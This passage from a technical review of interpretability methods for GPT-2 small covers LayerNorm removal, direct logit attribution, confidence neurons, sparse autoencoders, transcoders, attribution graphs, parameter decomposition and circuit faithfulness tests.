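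The first position and end-of-text tokens have much larger scales than the rest, so Heimersheim gave them a separate constant and removed it towards the end. His fastest schedule replaced every scale except the final one at the same step. The extra constant and further training kept the model from breaking, but its loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1. His best schedule spread the replacements over several hundred steps and reached a loss of 3.000.

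Baroni and colleagues changed two things. Heimersheim had calculated the constants in advance, but the true scales drift as the weights change, so an old constant gives the model an unnecessary jolt. They instead kept updating each average until the moment of replacement. They also added a term to the training loss that evens out the scales across positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\;\mathbb{E}\big[(s - \hat s)^2\big]$$

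Here $s$ is the scale that the final LayerNorm computes at a single position, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the squared difference over all positions in a batch. The target $\hat s$ is the mean scale over all positions except the first position and end-of-text tokens. The final LayerNorm is a convenient place to apply this penalty because everything in the residual stream passes through it.

In a post about the work, Baroni and colleagues report that the 2024 code had a bug and did not correctly apply the special constant for the first position. Fixing the bug made the replacements smoother, but removing the constant at the end then almost always ruined the run. Their final schedule has no special constants. For GPT-2 small, it replaces the 37 scales between steps 20 and 104 and stops at step 300, after about 157 million tokens and an hour and a half on one graphics card.

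The procedure is still delicate. Gradients sometimes exploded, most often while the true scale was being removed from the values, and the larger models needed a lot of compute-intensive tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, took 800 steps and 26 hours.

Replacing the scales one by one is not the only way to be gradual. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the LayerNorms together. Each layer computes a mixture of the two versions,

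$$\beta + g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{s} + (1-g)\,c\,\gamma'\odot(x-\mu\mathbf{1})$$

where $c$ is a constant fitted to the layer's own activations, $\gamma'$ starts as a copy of $\gamma$ and keeps training, and the shared gate $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Heimersheim had suggested a mixture of this kind but explored it only briefly.

### The cost in accuracy

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves predictions on OpenWebText whether or not LayerNorm is removed. To separate this effect from that of removing LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact and without the extra loss term. The table gives the average loss per token, where lower is better. The Pile is a more varied dataset that includes program code and legal documents, and the filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.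 The last row for each model comes from Kanavalau and colleagues.

| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| Small | Fine-tuned control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| Small | LN-free, one at a time | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Small | LN-free, faded out together | 3.069 | 2.833 | 2.842 |
| XL | Original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
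| XL | Fine-tuned control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| XL | LN-free, one at a time | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |
| XL | LN-free, faded out together | 2.531 | 2.650 | 2.400 |

On OpenWebText, the LN-free version of GPT-2 small has a lower loss than the original, but only because of the extra training. Its loss is 0.067 nats higher than the control's, so it gives the correct token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction.

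Heimersheim's best model had a loss only 0.034 higher than its own control, but it trained on almost four times as many tokens. The extra training may not explain the smaller gap, because Baroni and colleagues found that fine-tuning for longer left the gap about the same. On the Pile, Heimersheim's gap was 0.05. He estimated that a gap of this size is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters (the old count) to 93 million. That would not be worthwhile in a commercial product, but it matters less in a research model.

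He also tested the models on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage. The LN-free model scored 29.5% and the control 30.0%. Guessing would give 25%, so GPT-2 small is too weak at this task for us to learn much from the comparison.

### Five million per token

The loss of 130 for GPT-2 XL comes from three of the 10,000 test sequences. On the rest, the model behaves normally, and its median loss of 1.09 is close to the original's 1.01. In the three bad sequences, some tokens have losses of up to 5 million. Uniform guessing would give a loss of only 10.8, so the model was assigning the correct token a probability of effectively zero.

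In all three, the problem starts just after a line break, at a token such as a tab or a form feed that never follows a line break in the fine-tuning data. The first sign is a loss just above 50. In one sequence of program code, the loss then stays mostly moderate before it jumps to about 600,000, and it remains in the thousands or higher for every later token in the published listing. An oversized vector at one position can probably affect later positions this way because the attention heads copy from it without normalising it first.

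The original model can't fail this badly because its final LayerNorm gives every vector the same length before the unembedding, which puts a fixed limit on the gap between any two logits. Without that LayerNorm, the logits grow in proportion to the residual stream, and nothing stops the stream from growing on unfamiliar input.

Kanavalau and colleagues avoided this failure when they removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, getting a loss of 2.650 on the Pile. That is still 0.18 worse than the control, compared with 0.02 on the filtered version, so unusual tokens seem to remain a weakness. Keeping only the final LayerNorm gave a lower loss on the Pile, 2.530, but in GPT-2 large it gave a higher one, 2.786 compared with 2.654 when they removed every LayerNorm. These differences may therefore reflect the particular runs as much as the role of the final LayerNorm.

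### What becomes exact

With a constant final scale, removing a component $c$ from the final stream changes the logits by

$$\tilde W_U\left(\frac{x}{\bar s} - \frac{x-c}{\bar s}\right) = \tilde W_U\,\frac{c}{\bar s}$$

The left-hand side is the direct effect and the right-hand side is DLA, so the two agree by construction. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the actual next token. They measured the average absolute error of DLA across GPT-2 small's attention heads, as a percentage of the average absolute direct effect.

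| Version of GPT-2 small | DLA error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned control | 58% | 39–75% |
| LN-free | 0% | 0–0% |

The control rules out fine-tuning as the reason for the improvement. Its error is higher than the original's, though the intervals overlap too much to say that fine-tuning makes DLA worse.

However, we can also get exact direct effects in the original model by subtracting a component from the final stream and recomputing one LayerNorm, which takes very little compute. The advantage of the LN-free model is that its direct effects also add up. In the original, frozen-scale contributions sum to the output but don't predict the effect of removing a component, while the exact effects of removal don't sum to the output. With a constant scale, each component's contribution equals the effect of removing it, and the contributions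 sum to the output. In the earlier example with a scale of 2, component $c$ contributes 2 and the rest of the stream contributes 1. Removing $c$ lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing it still lowers the output by 2 if we remove the rest first.

Removing LayerNorm also makes the weights easier to read, because the varying scales that can reorder keys or distort comparisons between layers become known constants. Self-repair becomes easier to interpret, because it must come from a later component rather than from a change in the scale.

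Without LayerNorm, the model is still nonlinear because softmax and the GELU remain. These two cause most of the difficulty of following a signal through the 12 layers.

Software can also accidentally restore the old scale. According to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the model released in 2024 still contains LayerNorm modules, with settings altered to make their scale effectively constant. Users have to undo this workaround after loading the model and should configure TransformerLens for a model with no normalisation. Otherwise, the library's function for applying LayerNorm to separate parts of the stream, which people use for DLA, gives wrong results.

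### Attribution patching does not improve

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the errors in attribution patching, and removing it should have reduced those errors most for patches to the whole residual stream.

Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts from the indirect object identification task, varying the names, places and objects. They paired each prompt with versions in which the names appeared in every possible order. They then compared the estimated and actual effects of patching each position before every layer in the original model, the control and the LN-free model.

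The three models gave very similar results. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues added up the errors across positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the LN-free model was slightly worse, but by much less than the variation between layers.

According to the post, the remaining error probably comes from softmax and the MLPs. That fits with the success of relevance patching, which replaces the GELU's slope as well as holding LayerNorm's scale constant. But fine-tuning may have changed how nonlinearly the other components behave. If the LN-free model's attention is more often saturated, for instance, extra error from softmax could hide the gain from removing LayerNorm. The experiment also covers only one task and one kind of patch. Still, we can't expect removing LayerNorm alone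 to make attribution patching accurate for patches to the residual stream.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in the original model's last MLP, called confidence or entropy neurons, use the final LayerNorm scale to control the confidence of the model's predictions without changing which token it ranks highest. Stolfo and colleagues described this mechanism in 2024, and Baroni and colleagues used the LN-free models to check it.

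A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix shows that some of the stream's directions hardly affect any logit. The mechanism depends on these directions. A confidence neuron has large output weights and writes mostly along them, so it acts mainly by changing the final scale. If two tokens differ by 2 logits, one is 7.4 times as likely as the other. If a neuron then raises the scale by 25%, the difference falls to 1.6 and the ratio to about 5.

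With a constant scale, the neuron still writes to the residual stream but can no longer affect the logits. Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three neurons in the original, the control and the LN-free version of each model. In both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, replacing these neurons' activations with their averages no longer had any real effect on the loss once LayerNorm was removed.

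Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons considerably, and Baroni and colleagues don't have a good explanation for it. When they disabled the top three neurons one after another, they found that the neurons lower the model's confidence in GPT-2 small but raise it in GPT-2 XL, where their effect is about ten times weaker. The neurons affect the spread of the predictions roughly ten times as much as they affect the loss, so measuring only the loss would underrate them.

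### The oversized first token

LayerNorm also lets the original models keep a very long vector at the first position. In GPT-2 medium, its length jumps at layer 3 from about 500 to 3,600, which is close to ten times the length at other positions. It shrinks again in the last few layers. In GPT-2 small, the jump comes at layer 2.

LayerNorm removes this length before the sublayers read the stream, but the length still limits how much later layers can change the vector's direction. Adding a vector of length 50 to one of length 3,600 turns the longer vector by less than one degree. The heads in later layers therefore always receive nearly the same normalised vector at the first position, which is useful for an attention sink.

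The long vector also helps explain why replacing all the LayerNorm scales with constants at once breaks the model. A constant that suits ordinary positions would leave that vector several times too long.

The LN-free version of GPT-2 medium keeps the length of the first token's vector between about 300 and 500 in every layer. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the extra loss term, so the constant scale is enough to cause it. The attention sinks shrank much less, with the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falling from 55% to 45%. A long vector therefore can't be the only reason heads attend to the first token.

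### Overconfidence

The LN-free models are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely probability is spread over the vocabulary, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its predictions and how often they are right, also rose.

The preprint gives a calibration error of 0.034 for the LN-free model and 0.0019 for the original. The second number is outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, most likely because of a misplaced decimal point, since 0.019 is the middle of the interval. If the correct figure is 0.019, the error less than doubled rather than rising eighteenfold. The preprint compares the LN-free model with the original model, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning rather than the loss of LayerNorm.

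Losing the confidence neurons is an obvious cause, but Baroni and colleagues think that the effect is too large for it to be the only one. Kanavalau and colleagues offer another possible cause. If we lengthen the final stream $h$ slightly in a model without a final LayerNorm, the loss changes at the rate

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}\cdot h = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

where $z_i$ and $p_i$ are the logit and probability of token $i$, and $y$ is the correct token. If the correct token already leads by a margin $m$, this rate is at most $-(1-p_y)\,m$, so training can lower the loss just by making the stream longer. With a final LayerNorm the rate is zero, because the length has no effect. In small models trained on simple stories, Kanavalau and colleagues saw the logits grow rapidly when they removed the final LayerNorm. An extra loss that tied the scale to a fixed number largely prevented it. The loss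 term in the 2025 method doesn't tie it down in the same way, because its target moves with the batch.

This explanation is incomplete because it covers only tokens that the model already predicts correctly. When the correct token's logit is below the average $\sum_i p_i z_i$, lengthening the stream raises the loss, so training also favours a shorter stream. A full explanation would need to show why the balance between these two pressures leaves the model overconfident. Baroni and colleagues still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question in their ICLR slides.

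### Exact analysis of a slightly different model

Baroni and colleagues have made their claims more modest over successive versions of the paper. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, they concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a workshop version two months later, they said only that it was not essential for comparable performance. In the ICLR version, they limited the claim to "these models" and added "Small" to the title.

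Fine-tuning shows that GPT-2 can learn to work without a varying LayerNorm scale, but the confidence neurons show that the original model did use it. Heimersheim took the success of fine-tuning as evidence that treating LayerNorm as linear probably doesn't hide important behaviour. He also stressed that the original model doesn't work at all with constant scales. The evidence suggests that LayerNorm isn't very important for predicting text in general, but we can't infer from it how large the linearisation error is for a particular head on a particular prompt.

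We don't yet know how well circuits carry over to the LN-free model. Heimersheim left the question open, but was somewhat encouraged that other interpretability tools had transferred between related models. The LN-free model is trained only briefly from GPT-2 small's weights, so its circuits should be much closer to the original's than those of a model trained from a different random start. The confidence neurons stayed in the same places, and patching the residual stream on the name task gave similar results in all three versions. But those patches locate the information about names without identifying the heads that move it there, and the change in attention sinks shows that some heads' attention patterns shifted. Baroni and colleagues describe the internals as similar but advise caution about using the LN-free models as substitutes for the originals.

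A direct test would repeat the path patching used on the 2022 name circuit on the original model, the fine-tuned control and the LN-free model, and compare the heads it identifies in each. The control is needed because a head that changes its role in both fine-tuned models did so for reasons unrelated to LayerNorm.

The original GPT-2 small is better for measuring the effect of removing one head, because researchers can intervene exactly and don't have to assume that results transfer from the LN-free model. It is also the only choice for studying confidence or the first position's long vector. The LN-free model is more useful for splitting an output into many contributions or tracing paths through the weights, because the original's LayerNorm scales would require an approximation at every step. A researcher can then test the most important paths with a few interventions on the original.

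## Circuits built from learned parts instead of heads and neurons

In the LN-free model, the contributions of heads and neurons add up exactly, but each contribution can be hard to interpret because a single head or neuron often does several unrelated things. L5H5 and L6H9, for example, belong to both the name circuit and the year circuit. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Ablating such a head disturbs all its roles at once.

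The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, we can fit three directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. Three concepts can therefore share two dimensions if they rarely occur together. But each dimension then responds to at least two concepts, so neither represents a single concept.

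If this is right, we should look for the directions instead of interpreting the units that the architecture happens to provide.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

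Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the SAE and leaves the language model alone. A common version minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The first term encourages an accurate copy of $x$, and the second encourages most features to be zero. Without a limit on the length of the columns, training could reduce the second term by making the activations tiny and the columns long, without setting more features to zero.

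For GPT-2 small, most researchers use SAEs that Joseph Bloom released in 2024. They cover the residual stream at all 12 layers, and each SAE has 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the stream. The website Neuronpedia lists the features with labels written by other language models.

An SAE describes a vector without explaining how the model computed it. It also leaves an error, $x - \hat x$. To test a feature, a researcher can change its activation and add the error back, so everything else in the stream stays the same.

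Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on attention head outputs. For each layer, they joined the 64 numbers from each of the 12 heads into one vector, before multiplication by the output matrix $W_O$. Each feature's direction has 12 blocks, one per head, and the norms of the blocks show which heads produce the feature.

The features helped with the old question of why GPT-2 small has so many induction heads. They suggested that some of these heads, such as L5H1, respond mainly when a long stretch of text repeats, while L5H5 also responds when a short one does, and further tests supported this. On the name task, the features suggested that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". This is more specific than Wang and colleagues' proposal that the signal depends on the distance between the two mentions.

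### An audit of failures on the name task

A feature's label can make a correlation look like an explanation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used Bloom's SAE for the input to layer 8 to look for features that differ between prompts GPT-2 small gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The model failed 61 of the 300 name-task prompts. The feature that best separated the two groups, number 17,491, was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, and its label on Neuronpedia concerns cryptographic keys.

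The prompts used eight objects, one of which was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts with keys, but only 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same counts as for the keys prompts, and was almost inactive on the other seven objects. The audit averaged each feature over the last three tokens, which include "keys" in a prompt that ends with "gave the keys to", so the feature may only have detected that word.

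When the audit subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every position, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or one more failed prompt. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and this feature alone disrupts the name circuit. The cause could still lie in an earlier layer or in several features together.

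Further checks weakened the case for the feature. A simple classifier predicted failure as well from the raw 768 numbers as from the 100 best features, with an AUROC of 0.93 in both cases. When the audit generated new prompts with four other random seeds, a different feature ranked first each time, although the failure rate on prompts with "the keys" never fell below 75%. Without those prompts, only five features differed significantly between failures and successes, down from 146.

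A prompt counted as a success only if the model's first word was the right name, but sentences about giving keys to someone often continue with "the" instead of a name. GPT-2 small might therefore have failed many of these prompts even though it gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", in which case the name circuit would be working correctly. Comparing the logits of the two names would show whether this happened.

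### Transcoders

SAEs also leave in place the GELU neurons, which made later layers hard to read from their weights. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again with only a few active features.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) to connect features in different layers. Suppose feature $j$ in an earlier transcoder writes direction $d_j$, and feature $i$ in a later one reads direction $\tilde e_i$, with LayerNorm folded in. At the same position, $j$ directly contributes

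$$f_j \cdot \frac{\tilde e_i^{\top} d_j}{s}$$

to the input of $i$, where $s$ is the later LayerNorm's scale. The product $\tilde e_i^{\top} d_j$ depends only on weights, so we can compute it once for every pair of features. A prompt determines only $f_j$ and $s$. As with heads that feed one later head, the scale can't change which feature contributes most.

When they applied the method to the year task, transcoder features gave a tidier description than the neurons of MLP 10 had. Individual features respond to a range of start years and favour later end years.

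However, this describes the transcoder, which computes its features with ReLUs, whereas GPT-2 small's neurons use GELUs. Hanna and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the neurons read the start year, and the transcoder doesn't explain it either, even though it is a good substitute for them.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to whole prompts in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using larger models than GPT-2 small. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. A single feature can therefore replace a chain of similar features in successive layers.

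The method first runs the original model on one prompt and records its attention patterns and normalisation scales. It then replaces the MLPs with the transcoder and holds the patterns and scales fixed at their recorded values. The only nonlinear steps left are those that turn each feature's input into its activation, so everything between one feature and the next is linear.

For example, feature $j$ at position $q$ can affect feature $i$ at a later position $p$ through a single attention head. Its contribution along this path is

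$$f_j \cdot A_{pq} \cdot \frac{\tilde e_i^{\top}\, W_O \tilde W_V\, d_j}{s_q\, s'_p}$$

where $A_{pq}$ is the recorded attention weight, $s_q$ is the scale before the head, and $s'_p$ is the scale before feature $i$. Other paths have their own products of attention weights and matrices. Adding up all the paths from $j$ to $i$ gives one number, and these numbers are the edges of an attribution graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logits. Since a full graph is too large to read, the last step is to prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

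The contributions to a feature add up to its actual input because the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales are frozen at the values the model used. Freezing the LayerNorm scale has the same strengths and weaknesses here as in direct logit attribution. Removing a feature from the original model may change both the attention patterns and the scales, so Ameisen and colleagues tested claims from their graphs by changing features in that model.

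### Where the model attends, and what the transcoder misses

Freezing attention leaves out a large part of many explanations. In the name circuit, the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". An attribution graph with frozen patterns could show that a name mover copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to "Mary". The graph would therefore miss the step in which the model uses the repetition of "John".

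Adding more edges of the same kind to an attribution graph can't explain attention scores. An attention score multiplies a query from the attending position by a key from the attended position, so features contribute to it in pairs. Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention in 2025 by analysing these pairs.

Frozen scales have a similar blind spot, since they would hide most of what GPT-2 small's confidence neurons do.

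The transcoder also makes errors. Ameisen and colleagues add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version as a constant, so the graph reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt. Each constant appears in the graph as an error node, which has edges to later features but none coming in. If much of an answer comes from error nodes, that part can't be traced further back. The constants guarantee the exact output, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Without the constants, the largest transcoder on Anthropic's 18-layer test model matched the original's top prediction only about half the time.

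Even an accurate transcoder might compute its output differently from the MLP it replaces. One symptom is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every text in its training data, and we would learn nothing about general mechanisms from its graphs.

### Splitting the weights

The interpretability company Goodfire objects that SAEs decode the inputs and outputs of a computation instead of the model that performs it. Its researchers want to divide up the weights directly. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

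$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but here there can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, and the method chooses them by their effect on the model's output. A piece can span more than one head.

A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a mask $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, puts the altered matrices back into the model and compares its predictions with the original ones. A piece with importance 1 must stay unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1. The training loss penalises both changed predictions and high importance values, so the method favours sets of pieces from which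 the model needs only a few at a time.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Goodfire's researchers introduced in 2025, uses random masks. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Riggs applied it within a single layer of GPT-2 small and found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that nobody applying SPD had measured whether the decomposition holds under the worst choice of masks.

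Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps the random masks and adds masks that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible. Its developers applied it to every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model they had trained themselves, which has 67 million parameters, four layers and a residual stream as wide as GPT-2 small's. Nobody has yet decomposed GPT-2 small in this way.

### Removable in any combination

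The masks enforce a strict rule about which pieces count as unneeded. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the pair would pass a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together. But removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so under VPD's rule the model needs both.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the rule with a contrived decomposition. For each training text, we could invent one piece that produces the right output and call all the others unneeded on that text. We could then add a final piece so that they all sum to the original weights. Keeping only the needed piece would reproduce the model's output on every training text, but the pieces would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The rule excludes this decomposition because leaving some of the unneeded pieces switched on would ruin the output.

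The rule is also meant to let explanations be combined. If one set of pieces explains the output on one text and a second set explains the output on another, a model with both sets should still work on both texts, which ordinary circuits don't guarantee.

VPD produced about 10,000 pieces that the model ever uses, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each position. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same performance.

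| Weights in use | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The reduced model's loss is 0.23 higher than the original's, which makes it no better than the original was after an eighth of its training. The results are worse when an optimiser searches for the most harmful masks. With 20 optimisation steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. With 320 steps it reached 40, so the decomposition is far from one whose parts can be removed in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too much to ask, because an optimiser can exploit noise in circuits that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

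### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction. When they removed everything else, six pieces were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. The pieces form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other responds to "lost" by favouring words such as "her".

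But when the optimiser could choose how much of each remaining piece to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they can't counteract the parts of the model that make other words more likely. When Bushnaq and colleagues included harmful masks in the search, they needed 150 pieces, and even then the worst masks lowered the probability to 0.443.

They suspect that the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by masking. The name circuit in GPT-2 small passed its faithfulness test with every other head fixed at its average value. Nobody knows how it would do if an optimiser could choose the strength of each of those heads.

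### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods by replacing all four MLPs with transcoders or with VPD's pieces and measuring how much the model's loss increased. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, under all three ways of counting parts. However, the test favoured VPD because they had trained it to preserve the model's final output, while they had trained the transcoders to copy each layer's activations. When they matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it still performed better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

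The result on feature splitting is more convincing. VPD used no more pieces when it was given up to eight times as many, while larger transcoders used more features. The masks discourage splitting because narrow pieces that duplicate one another would interfere when several were switched on. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD was competitive with standard transcoders on a test of how coherent the parts are, in which a language model had to spot the odd text out.

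VPD also works on attention, where it supports the suspicion that heads are poor units of analysis. One head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, each spread over several heads. In the web version by Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), readers can remove the interaction between the two pieces and see attention to recent tokens collapse in every head that had a lot of it.

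Such pairs also address the question that frozen attention patterns leave open. Leaving out the model's position encoding and a constant factor, a head's attention score is

$$\sum_{c,c'} \frac{v_c^{\top} x_i}{s_i}\;\big(u_c^{\top} u_{c'}\big)\;\frac{v_{c'}^{\top} x_j}{s_j}$$

where $c$ runs over query pieces, $c'$ over key pieces, and $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the parts that belong to this head. Each term says how much one kind of query and one kind of key add to the score. The sum is exact for the actual input, apart from the small remainders, because it uses the scales that the model computed.

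### What happens to normalisation

The model in this study uses RMSNorm, which is equivalent to LayerNorm after folding. VPD computes RMSNorm exactly while learning the pieces. Every test of a mask runs the whole model with the scales recomputed, so a piece that matters only because it changes a scale still counts as important.

The last attention layer may contain an example. When the model had to close an angle bracket, removing all but one of the layer's relevant output pieces lowered the probability of the right answer only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining piece essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece does nothing more sophisticated than set the typical size of activations.

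The arrows between pieces are less exact because they come from gradients. The formula has no step for holding the RMSNorm scale constant, so they appear to be tangent approximations. Unlike the edges in Anthropic's graphs, they needn't add up to the actual input. They also have the same problem with saturated softmax as attribution patching.

An appendix describes RMSNorm as nonlinear but "not very functionally expressive" and expresses hope that its role will be easy to understand. This description is reasonable for understanding what a part computes, but it is little help in estimating the size of that part's effect, as the errors of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small show.

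### Training a readable model instead

All these methods are attempts to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models that are less tangled to begin with. They started from an architecture similar to GPT-2's and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in every matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

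They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might be able to find such a circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first.

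Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. A successful prediction like this is better evidence that researchers understand the circuit than a good score on the prompts used to find it.

The main limitation is scale. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has, although for a fixed number of nonzero weights, a larger model was more capable and easier to interpret. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

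Understanding a readable sparse model doesn't explain GPT-2 small either, because the two may solve the same task differently. To connect a sparse model to an existing one, Gao and colleagues train it together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. Training rewards the sparse model for predictions close to the original's, even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. They call the results so far preliminary.

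## Tests of whether a circuit explanation holds

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head name circuit achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. That figure depends on what they removed from the model, what they put in its place and how they averaged the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices and found that the same circuit could score much lower than 87% or well over 100%.

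### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues list six choices, besides the performance measure, that define a faithfulness test. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Units | heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | heads |
| What to replace | whole outputs (nodes), single connections (edges), full paths | nodes |
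| Replacement | zeros, noise, an average, activations from another prompt | average |
| Positions | all, or specific ones | specific ones |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt | damage |
| Target | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside |

Damaging everything outside the circuit is a stricter test than repairing the circuit in an altered run. In the repaired run, the restored signals can also travel through components outside the circuit, so a circuit with missing parts can still score well.

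The name circuit is a set of connections (edges), but Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing the whole outputs of heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. The version of the test that tracked both edges and positions matches the original hypothesis best, and its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores fell when the test ignored positions, and tended to fall when the replacement activations came from a single other prompt instead of an average.

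The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activations. Wang and colleagues used about seven per sentence template. The score was higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John …") than when it came second.

A circuit's score depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. If we average first, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit scores 2/2.25, or 89%. If we divide first, it scores 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, which averages to 138%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

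Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average, where its errors partly cancel, but not on many individual prompts.

### The replacement helps to define the task

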